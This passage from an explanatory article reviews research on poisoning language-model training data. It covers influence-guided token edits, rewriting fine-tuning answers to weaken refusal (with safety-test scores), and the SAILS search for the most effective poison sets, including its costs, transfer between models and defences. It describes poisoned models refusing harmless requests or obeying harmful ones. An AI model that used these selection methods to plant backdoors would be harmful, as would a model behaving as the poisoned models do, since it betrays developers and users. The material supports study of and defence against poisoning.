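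For a more realistic test, Rosser and colleagues used a language model with eight million parameters, trained on children's stories, and this time changed actual tokens. At each position, the attacker starts with the existing token, follows the gradient to gradually spread some weight over other tokens, then picks the token with the most weight. They edited 100 stories, changing about 19 tokens in each, to make the model predict one animal where it would normally predict another.

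The chosen animal's probability rose more than that of other animals, but the predicted word changed at only about 0.1% of positions. The edits covered about a tenth of each story, so a reader would probably notice them more easily than a faint change to a photograph. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full pretraining or later training.

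### Influential examples that matter only when rewritten

Infusion makes small changes to influential examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced the answers completely. They were studying how to steer models, but an attacker who can alter fine-tuning data could make the same changes.

They fine-tuned four open language models with one to seven billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer a question with no known answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on this behaviour. They then took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, retraining the model each time.

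Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the same examples with answers that declined the question made the model decline more often, and rewriting them with answers that tried to respond made it decline less. These effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

Deleting an example only removes its existing push on the model, and other examples may well give a similar push, whereas rewriting its answer replaces that push with a different one. If an example moves the model one unit towards declining, deleting it removes that unit and doubling its weight adds another. A new answer might move the model five units in either direction. An attacker can't use the influence score to predict the result of the rewrite, because the score describes the original answer, but can still use it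 to find questions closely connected to the behaviour.

For an attacker, the comparison with random examples matters most. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, this time targeting its refusal of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on five safety tests after the researchers rewrote answers to weaken refusal. Higher scores are safer, and "top" and "bottom" are the two ends of the influence ranking.

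| Test | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WJB-Harmful | 0.792 | 0.346 | 0.334 | 0.471 |
| DAN | 0.693 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.547 |
| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.573 | 0.445 | 0.488 |
| WildGuard | 0.937 | 0.677 | 0.514 | 0.657 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.631 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Average | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.455 | 0.549 |

Rewriting random examples lowered the average score by 0.256. Rewriting the examples ranked lowest by influence did no more damage on average, while rewriting those ranked highest lowered the score by 0.350, over a third more than random selection. Influence scores therefore helped the attacker, but most of the damage came from the new answers, which took no optimisation.

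In the first experiment, Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler method of selection, picking the questions that the model's own features marked most strongly as unanswerable. Rewriting the answers to these questions to discourage declining worked about as well as rewriting the examples chosen by influence. The simpler method did much worse at encouraging the model to decline, perhaps because many of the original answers already declined.

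### Choosing which examples to poison

The choice of examples matters much more when an attacker can add only a handful. Muhamed and colleagues found that attack success on LLaMA-3 ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the poison set, which they present as a problem for audits. A tester who tries a few random sets could conclude that a model is fairly safe when better-chosen examples would compromise it.

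SAILS is a program for finding the worst case. It starts with 500 random sets of poisoned examples and fine-tunes the model on each to see how well the attack works. A small language model then learns to predict the result from the text of a set. In each later round, this predictor scores 500,000 new sets without fine-tuning the model on them. SAILS then tests only ten: the eight with the best predictions and two chosen at random. It adds the results to the predictor's training data.

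The predictor learns from the loss on the attacker's chosen output instead of the success rate. In one test, 82% of random sets had a success rate of zero, so the success rate would have given the predictor little to learn from.

The table compares SAILS with the best of many random sets and with influence scores. The first three rows show the small-scale tests on LLaMA-3.

| Behaviour or task | Test runs | Best random set | Influence score | SAILS |
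|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 1,500 | 39% | 58% | 72% |
| Giving a fixed harmful output | 1,500 | 76% | 68% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 1,500 | 52% | 41% | 67% |
| Writing computer commands | 1,200 | 47% | 28%, with 10 runs | 67% |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 750 | 84% | Not reported | 91% |

The paper's abstract reports that SAILS leads influence scores by an average of 30 percentage points on LLaMA-3, but that figure compares 1,500 runs with ten. With equal numbers of runs, the lead is 21 points (77% against 56%). The lead over random search is smallest in the shopping test, where random search already did well.

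### Why adding up scores fails

An influence score rates each example separately, and the attacker chooses the set with the highest total. Muhamed and colleagues write the true success of a set as

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{i<j \in S} b_{ij} + \dots$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of example $i$ by itself and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having $i$ and $j$ together. Adding up scores keeps the $a_i$ and ignores everything after them.

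Two examples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative, because the model learns much the same thing from both, and complementary if it is positive. Suppose examples A and B would each raise success by 10 points and C by 6. A and B are nearly the same request, so together they raise it by only 12. A and C are quite different, and together they raise it by 21. Adding the individual scores gives 20 for A and B and 16 for A and C, so an attacker who relies on these sums picks A and B, the worse pair.

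The actual interactions between examples were stronger than this. In the refusal test, Muhamed and colleagues built a set one example at a time, testing every possible addition. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually gave only 49% together, and four copies of the best one gave 0%. The best set covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. Presumably, varied requests teach the model that the trigger matters whatever the subject, whereas four copies of one request let it associate the behaviour with that request alone.

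Penalising the selection of similar examples improved the influence method. In larger tests, the improved method came close to SAILS on refusing harmless requests (76% against 80%) but remained well behind on the fixed harmful output (49% against 69%), so variety explains only part of what makes a set of examples effective.

Giving an attacker more candidate examples can make the attack less successful, even though the larger pool still contains all the old options. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 examples for a small model, the sets chosen by influence score had higher scores, but their success fell from 36% to 16%. The score is only an estimate, and a search through a larger pool finds more examples whose scores are too high. These displace better examples, and the attacker tests only the ten sets with the highest total scores.

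Ordinary random error would usually reduce the benefit of a larger pool without reversing it. The fall suggests that the most extreme scores were badly wrong, or that the examples with those scores were too similar to work together. SAILS improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool. It also relies on estimates, but it repeatedly tests promising sets and corrects its predictor.

The same problem appeared when the researchers edited the text of an example to raise its influence score. The edits could roughly double the score, but the success rate stayed between 9% and 13% for two of the behaviours, while for the third it rose from 38% to 69%. An attacker therefore has to fine-tune a model to find out whether such edits help.

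### When does optimisation repay its cost?

Selection is most clearly worthwhile when the attacker can add only a few examples and can repeat the victim's training with little compute. Muhamed and colleagues chose such conditions, using the smallest number of poisoned examples that had some success. In the small tests on LLaMA-3, this was two to five, alongside 100 or 200 clean examples. In the refusal test, a fourth well-chosen example added 43 percentage points, more than SAILS gained over random search in any of the tests. An attacker who can add a few extra examples may therefore not need to choose them so carefully.

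The search isn't expensive for a small model. One test run took about three minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and Muhamed and colleagues estimate that their searches cost roughly $75 to $150 in cloud computing. With about 1,000 clean examples and longer training, a run took 40 minutes, so 1,500 runs would take 1,000 hours. They avoided most of that time by training the predictor on small runs and then testing only about ten sets at the larger size. Success averaged 69%, compared with 49% for the best influence method and 28% for random sets.

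An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model gains less from optimisation. The researchers took sets that SAILS had chosen for LLaMA-3 and tried them on nine other models. The best of ten SAILS sets beat the best of ten random ones on six models for two of the behaviours, and on four models for the third. This is only slightly better than chance, and it resembles the poor transfer of optimised images between networks. The attacker would have to repeat the search on the victim's model or a similar one. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service makes this possible even if it keeps the model's internals secret.

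There is no comparable evidence that optimisation helps in pretraining. An attacker can't repeat the training of a large model hundreds of times, and Infusion, which avoids repeated training, has so far had only small effects on language models. A simple backdoor takes so few documents that optimisation can do little to reduce the number. Changing a model's opinions takes many more, but optimising the wording did not help planted text pass the filters, and no one has yet shown that the effects of optimised text survive instruction tuning better than those of handwritten text.

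It also isn't known how well carefully chosen poison would evade a defence. Muhamed and colleagues selected poison sets only for their success and didn't test them against filters or other active defences. The most effective requests tended to ask for long, open-ended answers, while the poisoned reply was often a short fixed phrase. A filter could look for that mismatch, and an attacker who had to avoid the mismatch would have fewer sets to choose from.
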